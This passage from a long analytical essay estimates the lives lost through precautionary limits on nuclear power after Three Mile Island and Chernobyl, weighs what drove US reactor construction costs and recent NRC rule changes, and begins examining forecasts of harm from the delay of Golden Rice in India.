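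Two further assumptions raise the death toll: that the extra nuclear power always replaces the dirtiest fuel first, and that each million tonnes of carbon dioxide from a power plant corresponds to 40 deaths. Poberejsky and Gex derived that rate from a federal forecast. The European coal study by Markandya and Wilkinson, which they also cite, implies about 24.5 deaths. If we use that lower rate, keep reactors at their usual size and suppose that the accident prevented 100 reactors instead of 200, the toll falls to about 380,000, which is a sixth of the published figure but still about 9,000 deaths a year.

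### Chernobyl and 318 million life-years

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, study the whole world. They compared how fast the number of operating reactors grew before and after the Chernobyl accident in the 34 countries that have ever had one. After 1986, the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year. Over 38 years, this gives

0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors.

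In the simplest version of the comparison, the whole drop occurred in democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. The size of the drop is very uncertain, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 710 missing reactors. When Makarin and colleagues adjusted for national income, the drop more than doubled, which would mean about 880 missing reactors. They therefore based their total on the lowest of their three worldwide estimates.

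Chernobyl can't have caused most of the drop in the United States. Makarin and colleagues extend the earlier American trend and conclude that the country lost 173 reactors, which account for 141 million of the 318 million life-years. But the American reactors that opened in the 1980s had received their permits in the 1970s, and the NRC issued no permits after 1979. The fleet would therefore have stopped growing once utilities finished those reactors, even without Chernobyl. The accident may have helped to prevent a revival. Poberejsky and Gex blame Three Mile Island for the loss of largely the same reactors, so the two estimates can't be added together.

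The economist Alex Tabarrok suggests in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* that Three Mile Island had surprisingly little effect, because the number of American reactors kept rising until 1986. But we would expect that rise even if the accident had ended all new projects, because 52 of the reactors under construction at the time of the accident opened in the 1980s and 1990s.

The same delay is a problem for the worldwide figure. An average reactor takes more than seven years to build and start up, so a sudden fall in openings in 1986 mostly reflects decisions made around 1980. In an earlier abstract, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, Qian (2023) says that projects already under way in democracies took longer to finish. This could explain an immediate slowdown, though a delayed reactor is a smaller loss than one that never opens. Scientific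 American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as only one factor in the decline.

### From missing reactors to lost years

To estimate the harm, Makarin and colleagues used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 of how much light airborne particles absorb and scatter. They compared the air in the city nearest to each nuclear plant before and after the plant's first reactor started. With China excluded, the particle measure fell by about a fifth. They converted this into fine-particle pollution, then into life expectancy with the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, and multiplied by the population. Each additional plant saved 816,058 life-years, so 389 of them would have saved about 318 million.

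A fifth is a lot for one power station, because much of a city's pollution comes from traffic, heating and industry. Air quality was not already improving before the plants opened, which supports the estimate, but a government that opens a nuclear plant may close old factories or coal plants in the same years. The estimate also depends largely on countries that are not democracies, because democracies opened very few plants after 2000, yet nearly all the reactors that were never built would have been in democracies. Tabarrok also thinks the life-expectancy index is somewhat high, although he accepts the general conclusion.

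Makarin and colleagues call the calculation preliminary and warn that it "should not be interpreted literally", because their pollution data begin long after Chernobyl and a nuclear plant in the 1980s may have replaced more or less fossil fuel than one does now. They offer it to illustrate how large the harm to health could be. The estimate has been repeated more widely than this warning justifies. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, for instance, reports both the 389 unbuilt plants and the 318 million life-years.

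Makarin and colleagues have since raised the estimate to 380 million life-years lost, in an abstract for a January 2025 conference session, listed in the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025). They don't explain the increase there. In the online list *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress*, Makarin promises a major revision.

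The 2024 calculation overstates the loss even if Chernobyl prevented all 389 missing reactors from being built. One reason is that it credits each reactor with 816,058 life-years, which is the benefit of a whole plant, and a plant often has several reactors. The United States has 93 reactors at 54 plants, or about 1.7 per plant. At that ratio, the missing reactors would have made up 226 plants, and the loss falls to about 184 million life-years.

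Second, people gain the full increase in life expectancy only if they breathe the cleaner air all their lives. The calculation counts the full gain for every missing plant, including those that would have opened last. If the plants had opened at an even pace over the 38 years, the average one would have run for 19 years so far, about a quarter of a lifetime. Correcting for this as well brings the loss since 1986 down to about 47 million life-years.

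Death rates for coal give a rough check. If each missing reactor had a capacity of one gigawatt and ran 80% of the time, the 389 would have generated about 52,000 terawatt-hours by now. If all of it had replaced coal, it would have prevented 1.3 million deaths at the European rate, or 4.8 to 11.6 million at the higher global rates that Our World in Data suggests. At ten years of life lost per death, that is 13 to 116 million life-years. The corrected figure of 47 million fits, but 318 million is nearly three times the top of that range.

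### What a slower building trend does to the total

The published total assumes that without Chernobyl, reactor fleets would have kept growing for another 38 years at their average pace from before 1986. The regression implies a net gain of about 12.6 reactors a year worldwide before the accident and 2.4 a year afterwards. If the earlier pace had continued, there would now be about 830 reactors instead of about 440.

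But the boom might have slowed anyway, and the table shows two possible slowdowns. In the second row, growth falls to half its earlier pace in 1986 and stays there. In the third, it declines steadily and reaches the actual pace after 20 years. The last column includes both corrections, for the number of reactors per plant and for how long each plant would have run, and assumes a lifetime of 75 years.

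| Growth without Chernobyl | Missing reactors | Life-years lost, published method | Life-years lost, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace continues | 389 | 318 million | 47 million |
| Half the earlier pace | about 150 | about 120 million | about 18 million |
| Declines to the actual pace over 20 years | about 100 | about 80 million | about 20 million |

The published method's estimate of the loss is 60% to 75% lower with a slower trend. The corrected figures for the two slower trends are almost the same because the missing reactors in the third row, though fewer, would mostly have opened early and run for decades.

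Even 18 million life-years, at ten years per death, equals 1.8 million deaths, or 30 times the highest estimate for Chernobyl itself. If the accident cut construction by that much, Tabarrok is right that the reaction to it killed far more people than the radiation did. The least certain step in the calculation is how many of the missing reactors went unbuilt because of Chernobyl.

In *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017), Peter Lang makes the bolder assumption that the growth and falling costs of nuclear power's early years would have continued until 2015. Extra reactors could then have replaced between 69,000 and 186,000 terawatt-hours of coal and gas power and prevented up to 9.5 million deaths. The upper figure for electricity is almost twice what all the world's reactors generated between 1965 and 2021. New technologies often grow very fast at first because they start from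 almost nothing, so the early years are a poor guide to the next four decades.

### The accidents that extra reactors might have had

More reactors would also have raised the chance of a meltdown. Makarin and colleagues leave this out of their total because meltdowns are too rare for them to estimate the benefit of having fewer reactors, but they acknowledge that this benefit could be very important.

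The 389 missing reactors would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years. If they were as safe as the average reactor, the accident rate from Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette that Jarvis and colleagues used for Germany implies a chance of roughly 8% to 18% of at least one more accident as bad as Fukushima or worse. If such an accident killed 60,000 people, the highest estimate for Chernobyl, and each of them lost 20 years of life, the expected loss would be at most around 200,000 life-years, a small fraction of even the lowest figure in the table. The expected financial cost could exceed $100 billion if the accident cost as much as the upper estimate for Fukushima.

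In *What if Chernobyl had been a coal-burning power plant?*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2026) find that a Soviet coal plant producing the same electricity as Chernobyl from 1977 to 2023 would have caused far more early deaths than the disaster did.

Building fewer reactors may have made the existing ones more dangerous, because utilities kept old plants running past their planned retirement. Makarin and colleagues find that after Chernobyl, reactors in democracies became almost four years older on average relative to those in other countries. They predict from records of past incidents that this raised the risk of an accident by about a quarter of its average level. However, most of those incidents were much less serious than a meltdown, and non-democracies probably reported fewer of theirs, which makes the comparison less reliable.

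Newer designs should be safer. Their designers calculate that they would have between 3 and 60 core-damage accidents in 100 million reactor-years, compared with 1,000 for older designs. These calculations deserve some scepticism, because the rate for older designs works out to one accident every 100,000 reactor-years, and the world's power reactors have had three major accidents with meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years.

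### How fossil-fuel interests used the fear

Makarin and colleagues mostly study a different question, who turned the fear into policy. They argue that companies and unions that depended on fossil fuels took advantage of that fear. The American coal industry had been lobbying against federal support for nuclear power since the 1960s, long before either accident.

One study matched donations from 381 fossil-fuel companies with votes in Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, members of Congress became less likely to vote for nuclear power when they received more of this money, almost entirely in close votes, where the money would have been most useful. There was no such pattern before the accident. This doesn't show that the donations changed anyone's vote, since companies may have given more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. Some of the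 study's classifications of bills are also debatable. It counts a bill to build permanent stores for radioactive waste as anti-nuclear, although the industry needed somewhere to put its waste.

Donations from fossil-fuel companies also rose by about 40% relative to those from other firms in the 1986 election cycle. That result is only weakly significant, and 16 of the cycle's 24 months had passed before the Chernobyl accident. The companies did not buy more newspaper advertising after the accident, but newspapers that already carried more of their advertisements increased their anti-nuclear coverage more than others. A newspaper with twice the share of such advertising published roughly 20% more anti-nuclear articles, perhaps because its managers did not want to upset an important customer.

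The British evidence is more convincing. Mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament, so it is easy to see who had ties to coal. After Chernobyl, the number of anti-nuclear speeches each of these members gave per year rose by about one and a half more than it did for other members. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change. The mining-sponsored members also did not start talking more about health or clean water, which they might have done if they had simply become more worried about public safety. However, the increase came mainly from 1987 onwards, when coal mines were closing rapidly, so these members had a growing reason to attack coal's competitor even without an accident. Parliament also rarely voted on nuclear power, so the speeches may have had little effect on what Britain built.

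In her 2023 abstract, Qian adds that construction slowed more in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. This fits the lobbying explanation, but a country with plenty of its own coal or gas also has less need for reactors.

This evidence doesn't show how many reactors lobbying prevented, and the figure of 389 would be the same if nobody had lobbied. But it does complicate the claim that fear caused the restriction. If Makarin and colleagues are right, public alarm did much of its damage by giving nuclear power's competitors an opportunity. If the public had been calmer, those competitors would have had less to exploit, but they would still have had a commercial reason to demand stricter rules for reactors.

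## How far safety rules explain the cost of reactors

American regulators rarely stopped a reactor by refusing it a permit. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022), a study of American licensing records, found that when an application for a construction permit failed, it was because the utility had withdrawn it. A few utilities withdrew because the regulator's staff had signalled doubts, but many gave up on reactors because costs had risen too high or the demand they had forecast never appeared. So if precaution prevented reactors from being built, it did so largely by making them more expensive.

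American reactors cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s, while the most expensive of those finished after the Three Mile Island accident cost nearly $11,000, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026). These figures are in 2010 dollars and are overnight costs, which leave out interest by assuming that a plant is built instantly. If safety rules caused most of this increase, we can blame precaution for more of the deaths attributed to a lack of reactors than if they caused only a little of it.

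### How a safety rule adds to the bill

A new rule costs most when it arrives halfway through construction. Workers may have to tear out finished concrete or piping, and other crews wait while engineers redesign the plant. The government's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to design and build a reactor, grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and Pielke reports that the changes often applied to plants already under construction. The count somewhat exaggerates the growth in rules, since Benson points out that the guides were not binding and that many early ones may have explained existing requirements.

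In 1971, opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland persuaded a federal appeals court that the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the NRC, had to write its own environmental impact statements. Licensing then stopped for 18 months. Construction permits issued before the ruling had taken an average of 14 months, but applications under review at the time took 40, and later ones took 33. Reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling does not explain all of the increase.

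Builders also had to prove that they had done the work correctly. In the 1960s they followed fairly informal practices. During the 1970s regulators began to specify how to place concrete and test reinforcing bars, and late in the decade they began stationing their own inspectors at building sites. After Three Mile Island they demanded more records.

Radiation rules add a different kind of cost. They rely on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that no dose is entirely safe. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours nuclear power, describes the model as a conservative response to the uncertainty about low doses. Because the model treats even doses below the legal limit as carrying some risk, operators must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This means they have to keep trying to reduce doses even when they are already under the limit (Pappas,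 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). "Reasonably" has no fixed meaning, so it is hard to know when they have done enough.

The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, argues in *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that the largest costs are in the reactor's design. It gives the example of the EPR, the newest French design, which has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems. The EPR needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. The institute blames this on the effort to avoid minute risks from low doses of radiation. However, a second containment structure and extra cooling systems mainly protect against a meltdown, so a government could abandon ALARA and still want them.

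### Costs before and after Three Mile Island

The best-known evidence for the effect of regulation is *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Within the later group, the reactors that took longest also tended to have higher overnight costs. Interest can't explain this because overnight costs exclude it, so Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus suspect licensing delays and compulsory changes to half-built plants.

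The timing is consistent with safety rules raising costs, because the NRC paused licensing after the accident and introduced hundreds of new requirements. But the comparison groups reactors by when they were finished, so slow projects are more likely to count as post-accident. If two utilities each began a reactor in 1972, and the well-managed utility finished in 1978 while the badly managed one finished in 1984, only the second reactor would count as post-accident. Slow projects are usually expensive, so some of the 2.8-fold difference would exist even if the accident had changed nothing.

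Costs were also rising quickly before the accident. Among the 48 reactors that utilities began after 1966 and finished before it, construction costs rose by 190%, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Breakthrough Institute attributes much of this earlier increase to the Calvert Cliffs ruling. By its figures, however, reactors finished under the rules that followed the ruling cost only about 25% more than earlier ones. Even if the ruling caused that entire difference, most of the rise must have had other causes, perhaps including other safety rules.

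Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the study's data were unpublished, so nobody could check the results, and that its French figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, which lowers the total from €83 billion to €73 billion. The South Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility, without an independent audit. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that the number of South Korean reactors ranges from 24 to 28 across the study. South Korea had only 24 in 2014, so some of the costs may be estimates for unfinished plants.

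These are serious objections to the study's conclusions about other countries, but they hardly affect the American comparison. Koomey and colleagues accept that the accident raised costs, partly through new regulations. They dispute how much of the industry's decline the accident explains, since many of the cancellations came before it.

Both groups also think it is misleading to leave out interest, as overnight costs do. Interest makes up an average of 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor, and the share grew as construction slowed and interest rates rose. It was about 35% of the total cost for plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later. A plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would therefore cost about $1.5 billion in total at the earlier share and almost $2.9 billion at the later one. Counting interest strengthens the case against regulation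 in one respect, because any delay that rules caused was more expensive than overnight costs suggest. But it also means that high interest rates added a lot to the cost of reactors for reasons unrelated to fear of radiation.

*Apples and oranges* (Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, 2017) replied that critics of the original research were mixing up different measures, such as the trend in actual costs and the gap between a plant's estimated and final cost. A reactor can go far over an unrealistic budget and still cost no more than the one before it. Even so, the overruns that Gilbert and colleagues report are useful evidence. On average, reactors cost 117% more than planned, hydroelectric dams 71% more, and coal, gas and similar plants only 13% more. Dams face no radiation rules, so much of reactors' overruns may come from building something huge and complicated on site.

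### Dividing up the increase

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, tried to measure the causes directly. They first checked whether reactors got cheaper with practice. Across 107 American plants, cost slightly more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that American utilities had built most often, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Plants of the same design were not identical, but this is still evidence against blaming the increase mainly on a lack of standardisation.

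They then took a typical Westinghouse plant and divided its cost into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or the supervision of workers. For each account, they calculated

share of the increase = (account's cost in 1987 − its cost in 1976) ÷ (plant's cost in 1987 − its cost in 1976).

Indirect costs made up 72% of the increase. These include engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, but not the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself. The 72% covers all indirect costs, whatever caused them, though Pielke lists regulatory reviews among them and puts the figure under the heading of regulatory change during construction. A government database from the period lists new safety rules as a cause of many of these costs, along with rework, inflexible quality requirements and low morale, but it does not give the contribution of each.

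Eash-Gates and colleagues studied in detail the containment building, the steel and concrete structure meant to keep radioactive material in during an accident. The direct cost of building it more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They calculated how much of the increase came from changes in wages, prices, wall thickness and the speed of work, then used patents, journal papers and engineering knowledge to judge what caused each change.

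| Cause | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Safety inspections and procedures that slowed the work | about 30% |
| Research and development, including new designs | about 30% |
| Declining performance on site for other reasons | about 40% |

The last figure is roughly what remains after the other two. The 30% for safety is probably too low, because the new designs were partly meant to make reactors safer. In the latest design, natural air flow can cool the reactor in an emergency, but this required a separate steel shell five times as thick as the old liner. Counting all the research and development as a safety cost doubles the share to about 60%. The share would be even higher if constant inspections had damaged workers' morale.

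Neither percentage applies to a whole power station. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3% to 4% of the plant's cost in the 1970s and 1980s, and because the building's main purpose is safety, its cost is probably more sensitive to safety rules than a turbine hall's. The percentages also don't measure how many of the reactors that were never built would have been built under looser rules. A small extra cost could have stopped a reactor that was barely worth building, but looser rules would not have led anyone to build one whose electricity nobody needed.

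### Demand, gas, interest and management

*Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, argues that technology enthusiasts pay too little attention to weak electricity demand and cheap natural gas. It accepts that over-regulation did harm, citing the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which its owner completed but never put into commercial service because of local opposition. It concludes that the three causes are hard to rank.

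The causes are a little easier to rank if we separate the two periods in which American nuclear construction failed. In the 1970s, rising construction costs, high interest rates and disappointing demand mattered more than gas. Interest rates and demand affect reactors more than most power plants, because a utility has to borrow heavily and wait many years before it can sell any electricity. Gas was not an important reason in that decade, and in 1970 a nuclear executive was predicting that utilities would eventually be unable to get it at all.

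Cheap gas was much more important after 2000, when the industry hoped for a revival. The NRC licensed 14 new reactors, but utilities completed only two, with the help of large government loans. The other 12 also had licences, so something else stopped their construction. Safety rules may still have made the designs too expensive, but new gas plants were cheap to build, fracking had made their fuel cheap, and electricity demand stopped growing after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, Davis (2011) judged that a revival had been unlikely even before Fukushima, and named construction cost as a key obstacle. Cheap gas and slow demand growth later put existing reactors under pressure too, according to Third Way's *Preserving America's Clean Energy Foundation*.

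Many projects were also badly managed. Utilities often began building before they had finished the design, which made expensive changes likely even without new rules. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite interviews indicating that skilled workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, overcrowded work areas and crews getting in each other's way. In a survey at six plants, missing tools and materials accounted for 27% of the unproductive time. Safety rules are unlikely to have caused those shortages. But the amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident, so rules probably reduced productivity further.

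The two reactors completed during the attempted revival, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, show how losing skills raises an industry's costs. Together they cost about $35 billion. The government's review, which Pielke summarises, attributes the high cost to an unfinished design, late deliveries and a workforce with little experience after a 30-year break in construction. Some components failed 40% to 80% of their tests and needed rework. At Vogtle and another recent site, workers installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. Vogtle 4 cost less than Vogtle 3, which suggests the workforce was relearning those skills.

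If fear helped to cause the 30-year break, it also helped to cause the inexperience that made Vogtle so expensive. A rule that delays construction also adds to the interest bill. Because precaution overlaps with the other causes, no study has produced a convincing percentage for each cause.

### France, South Korea and China

Other countries built similar reactors without the same steep rise in cost. The table shows overnight costs per kilowatt reported by Pielke. The figures for South Korea and Japan are in 2010 dollars.

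| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $3,500 (begun 1972) | $1,690 (begun 1997), then $1,762 to $2,061 (begun 2008–2013) |
| Japan | $1,300 to $2,400 (most of those begun in the 1970s) | $2,200 to $5,700 (begun from the 1980s on) |
| China | $5,180 (begun 1987) | $1,300 (most recent) |

France built each reactor in its first large series in 65 to 90 months. Costs rose only modestly within the series, then rose further when the country switched to more complex designs. Koomey and colleagues think the official French figures hide a significant increase, but they do not suggest it was as large as the American one.

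Much of the Asian cost data comes from the companies that build or own the reactors. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that independently verified costs are largely missing for China, Japan and South Korea. In 2012, South Korea had a scandal over the certification of reactor parts, which delayed several plants. Weaker quality control may therefore explain some of the country's low costs, but it seems unlikely to explain why they were at most half those in other rich countries.

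If these figures are roughly right, reactors do not have to become as expensive as they did in the United States. It is much less clear that regulation made the difference, because France, South Korea and China each relied on powerful state-owned companies that built many reactors in a row. China also cut costs by replacing imported components with domestic ones at about half the price. The United States had several competing manufacturers, dozens of utilities and a licensing system that allowed opponents to challenge each plant.

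ALARA in particular is a poor explanation for the difference, because countries around the world have adopted it. Sudden rule changes during construction are a more plausible one, since American reactors were unusually exposed to them. The French experience also supports the LessWrong author's point about demand. In 1988 French reactors produced only 61% of what they could have produced at full power. Maintenance would have caused some of the shortfall, but France clearly had little reason to keep building at its earlier pace, however cheap the reactors were.

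The evidence indicates that safety rules were a major cause of the rise in American reactor costs, especially for reactors that were half built in 1979. It doesn't show that they were the only important cause, or that utilities would have built hundreds more reactors under lighter rules. The Breakthrough Institute itself accepts that there were other causes, including inflation in the 1970s and utilities' ability to pass their costs on to customers.

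### What the rules bought

A rule that raises costs may still be worthwhile if it makes reactors safer. Benson tested whether rules had this effect by counting the incident reports that American operators had to file with the NRC, which covered problems such as emergency shutdowns, failed safety equipment and excessive releases of radiation. The data cover 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020. Benson compared reactors in the same year, adjusting for factors including their age, their size and the experience of the firms that built them.

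Reactors that had waited longer for an operating licence had fewer incidents. An increase of 1% in the review time went with a fall of about 0.4% in reports. Reviews averaged 21 months before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for applications filed after it, or 3.9 times as long. The expected number of reports would then fall to

3.9^(−0.4) ≈ 0.58

of its earlier level, a reduction of 42%. This is a substantial benefit if the longer reviews caused it, which Benson does not claim to have shown. Reviews took place while the plants were under construction, so a long review sometimes just meant that the utility had run short of money.

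The other five measures of scrutiny had no visible link with safety. These were the time it took to get a construction permit, the number of documents that state governments filed at each of the two licensing stages, and the number of changes to the safety analysis at each stage. Still, licensing took 9% to 10% longer where a state was substantially more active than average, and from the 1970s on, states with liberal politics were the most active at the operating-licence stage. Political opposition therefore seems to have delayed reactors without making them safer, as critics of precaution would expect. But Benson also describes an earlier study of licensing hearings, Cohen (1979), which found that most delays came from the NRC staff's own uncertainty about safety.

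The typical reactor filed 97% fewer incident reports in 2020 than in 1984. Because this compares the same reactors over time, stricter original licensing cannot explain the improvement, most of which must have come from how people ran the reactors or from later changes. Most of the reported incidents were minor, and the number of minor incidents may be a poor guide to the chance of a meltdown.

The Breakthrough Institute argues that American reactors were already very safe before Three Mile Island, because the accident did no detectable harm to public health. This is a good reason not to assume that every later rule was necessary. But the containment building, which was also an expensive precaution, kept most of the radiation in.

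Suppose a set of rules adds $1 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt reactor that runs for 40 years at 80% of capacity. If prevented deaths are the only benefit counted, and each statistical life is valued at $10 million, the rules would have to prevent roughly 100 deaths to justify their cost, or about 0.36 per terawatt-hour. That is 12 times nuclear power's recorded death rate of 0.03, so the rules would be worth their cost only if reactors would have been far more dangerous without them.

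The result changes if we include the financial cost of an accident. Two accidents with very large releases in roughly 20,000 reactor-years imply a 0.4% chance over the life of one reactor. If such an accident cost $750 billion, the upper estimate for Fukushima, the expected loss would be $3 billion per reactor, and the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented a third of it. American reactors were probably safer than this average, which includes Chernobyl, so the rules would have had less risk to remove. Still, one can think both that fear of radiation was greatly exaggerated and that some expensive safety rules were worth having.

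### The new American rules

The United States is now changing many of these rules. In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to license reactors faster and to reconsider the no-threshold model and ALARA. The Department of Energy, which oversees its own reactors, dropped ALARA in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA as well. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), considers this the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. But the dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same, and they are still based on the no-threshold model, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). In place of ALARA, operators would have to take specific measures that become stricter as doses approach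 the limit.

Operators could also decline further measures that cost too much. The proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost, according to the American Institute of Physics. A person-rem is a total dose of one rem (ten millisieverts), whether received by one person or spread over several. Extra shielding that spared 20 workers 0.05 rem each would save one person-rem, so an operator could refuse to install it if it cost more than $5,200. Under the no-threshold model, one rem adds very roughly 1 in 2,000 to a person's risk of dying of cancer, so the figure values a prevented death at about $10 million.

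In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the NRC is weakening protection even though it has confirmed the basic science behind the model. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that the proposal only removes ambiguity. According to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, Nieh expects no major changes at existing large reactors but thinks that companies designing smaller ones could move faster. If he is right, the proposal will not endanger many people or save existing plants much money. It was still a proposal when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it in late August in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, and officials expected to issue the final version in November.

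The NRC has moved faster on licensing. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly the most consequential in a generation. In October it finished a rule that lets companies applying for a commercial licence use results from government-authorised demonstration reactors. Another October rule aims to settle most disputed licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months. Hearings will now run alongside the NRC staff's technical review instead of after it (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November the agency told its independent safety committee to concentrate on new designs and the most important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*,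 2026).

These final rules could save time and interest, but they would not have solved the problems at Vogtle, which already had its licence and ran into trouble during construction. Lowering the required strength of the containment building might save more. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the amount of steel reinforcement in the concrete had the largest effect on the building's future cost, and that the requirement to withstand an airliner impact limits how much builders can reduce the steel. The NRC proposed an expiry date for its rule on aircraft impacts, then withdrew the proposal after objections and postponed the decision, according to JD Supra's *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*.

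These changes are too recent to have affected what reactors cost. The rule on hearings was not due to take effect until early December 2026, and it applies only to cases that open after that. A wave of new orders would not prove that the old rules had been the main obstacle, because data centres are pushing up electricity demand and making every kind of power plant more attractive. The evidence would be stronger if reactors licensed under the new rules cost much less per kilowatt than Vogtle did, especially if the savings were larger than experience alone would bring.

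## Golden Rice: forecasts of the harm from delay

Every figure for the lives lost to Golden Rice's delay is a forecast, because nobody has measured whether people who live on the rice fall ill or die less often. Estimates of the harm from having too few nuclear reactors can draw on decades of reactor operation, but Golden Rice has almost no such record. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* reports that Philippine farmers had harvested about 100 tonnes when a court stopped them in 2024. At 35 kilograms per child, that would feed roughly 2,900 young children for a year.

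### The rice and the deficiency

The human body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, an orange pigment. Rice plants produce this pigment in their leaves but not in the part of the grain that people eat. In the 1990s the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer added genes that restart production in the grain, which turns it yellow. Their first version contained only 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids (beta-carotene and related pigments) per gram. A second version, which they developed with the agricultural company Syngenta, contains up to 37, according to *From disagreements to dialogue*. Farmers in poor countries who earn less than $10,000 a year may grow it without paying for a licence and replant their own seed.

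The level dropped when breeders crossed the second version into varieties that Asian farmers grow. Those lines contain 3.5 to 10.9 micrograms per gram, but 100 grams of uncooked rice could still supply 30% to 40% of a child's recommended daily vitamin A, according to *Multiplying the efficiency and impact of biofortification through metabolic engineering*.

Vitamin A deficiency damages the eyes and weakens the immune system, so children die of infections such as measles and diarrhoea that they might otherwise survive. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* quotes a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that 250,000 to 500,000 deficient children go blind every year and half of them die within twelve months.

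Some advocates of Golden Rice have counted every death from vitamin A deficiency as harm from delay. In Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity*, Bjørn Lomborg writes that about eight million children died of the deficiency during 12 years of delay, and asks whether opponents of GM food are partly responsible. Dubock (2017), in *An overview of agriculture, nutrition and fortification, supplementation and biofortification*, puts the toll at 4,500 preventable child deaths a day, or 1.6 million a year. Both figures are far above most other estimates, and they include children who eat little rice or whom Golden Rice would not have saved. To estimate the harm from delay, we need to know what share of the deaths Golden Rice would have prevented.

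### Forecasts for India

India has more children with vitamin A deficiency than any other country that might grow the rice, so the early forecasts concentrated on it. In *Genetic Engineering for the Poor* (2008), Stein, Sachdev and Qaim estimated that India lost 2.3 million DALYs a year to the deficiency, partly through about 71,600 child deaths. They then estimated how much of this burden would remain with low and high uptake of Golden Rice.

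With low uptake, the rice would save about 204,000 DALYs a year, or 9% of the burden. The economists Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) ran their own model on both scenarios in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, and their results imply that high uptake would save almost seven times as much, roughly 1.4 million DALYs a year. If deaths fell in proportion, the rice would save about 6,400 children a year with low uptake and 43,000 with high uptake. *From in planta Function to Vitamin-Rich Food Crops* estimates that the rice could avert over a million DALYs and 40,000 deaths a year, close to the high-uptake figures.

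Stein and colleagues estimated that Golden Rice would cost between $3.10 and $19.40 per DALY saved, much less than the alternatives even in their low case. But they were forecasting the benefit of a finished crop that the government had approved and farmers had adopted. They did not estimate how soon that could have happened, so we can't work out from their figures how much harm any delay caused.

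### What India's government must have feared

Wesseler and Zilberman wanted to explain why a government would turn down such a bargain. They used a real-options model, a method economists borrowed from finance. It treats the chance to postpone an irreversible decision as valuable, because the decision-maker may learn something important by waiting.

In their model, India can approve the rice immediately and risk some irreversible harm, or wait until it knows whether the harm is real. They assume that the answer takes ten years on average to arrive and has a 50% chance of being reassuring. If it is reassuring, India approves the rice; if not, it never does. Using the low-uptake scenario and valuing each DALY at $500, they estimate that the rice is worth $2.76 billion to India if it does no harm. The two choices are then worth, in billions of dollars,

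approve now = 2.76 − feared harm

wait = 0.5 × 2.76 × 0.77 ≈ 1.07

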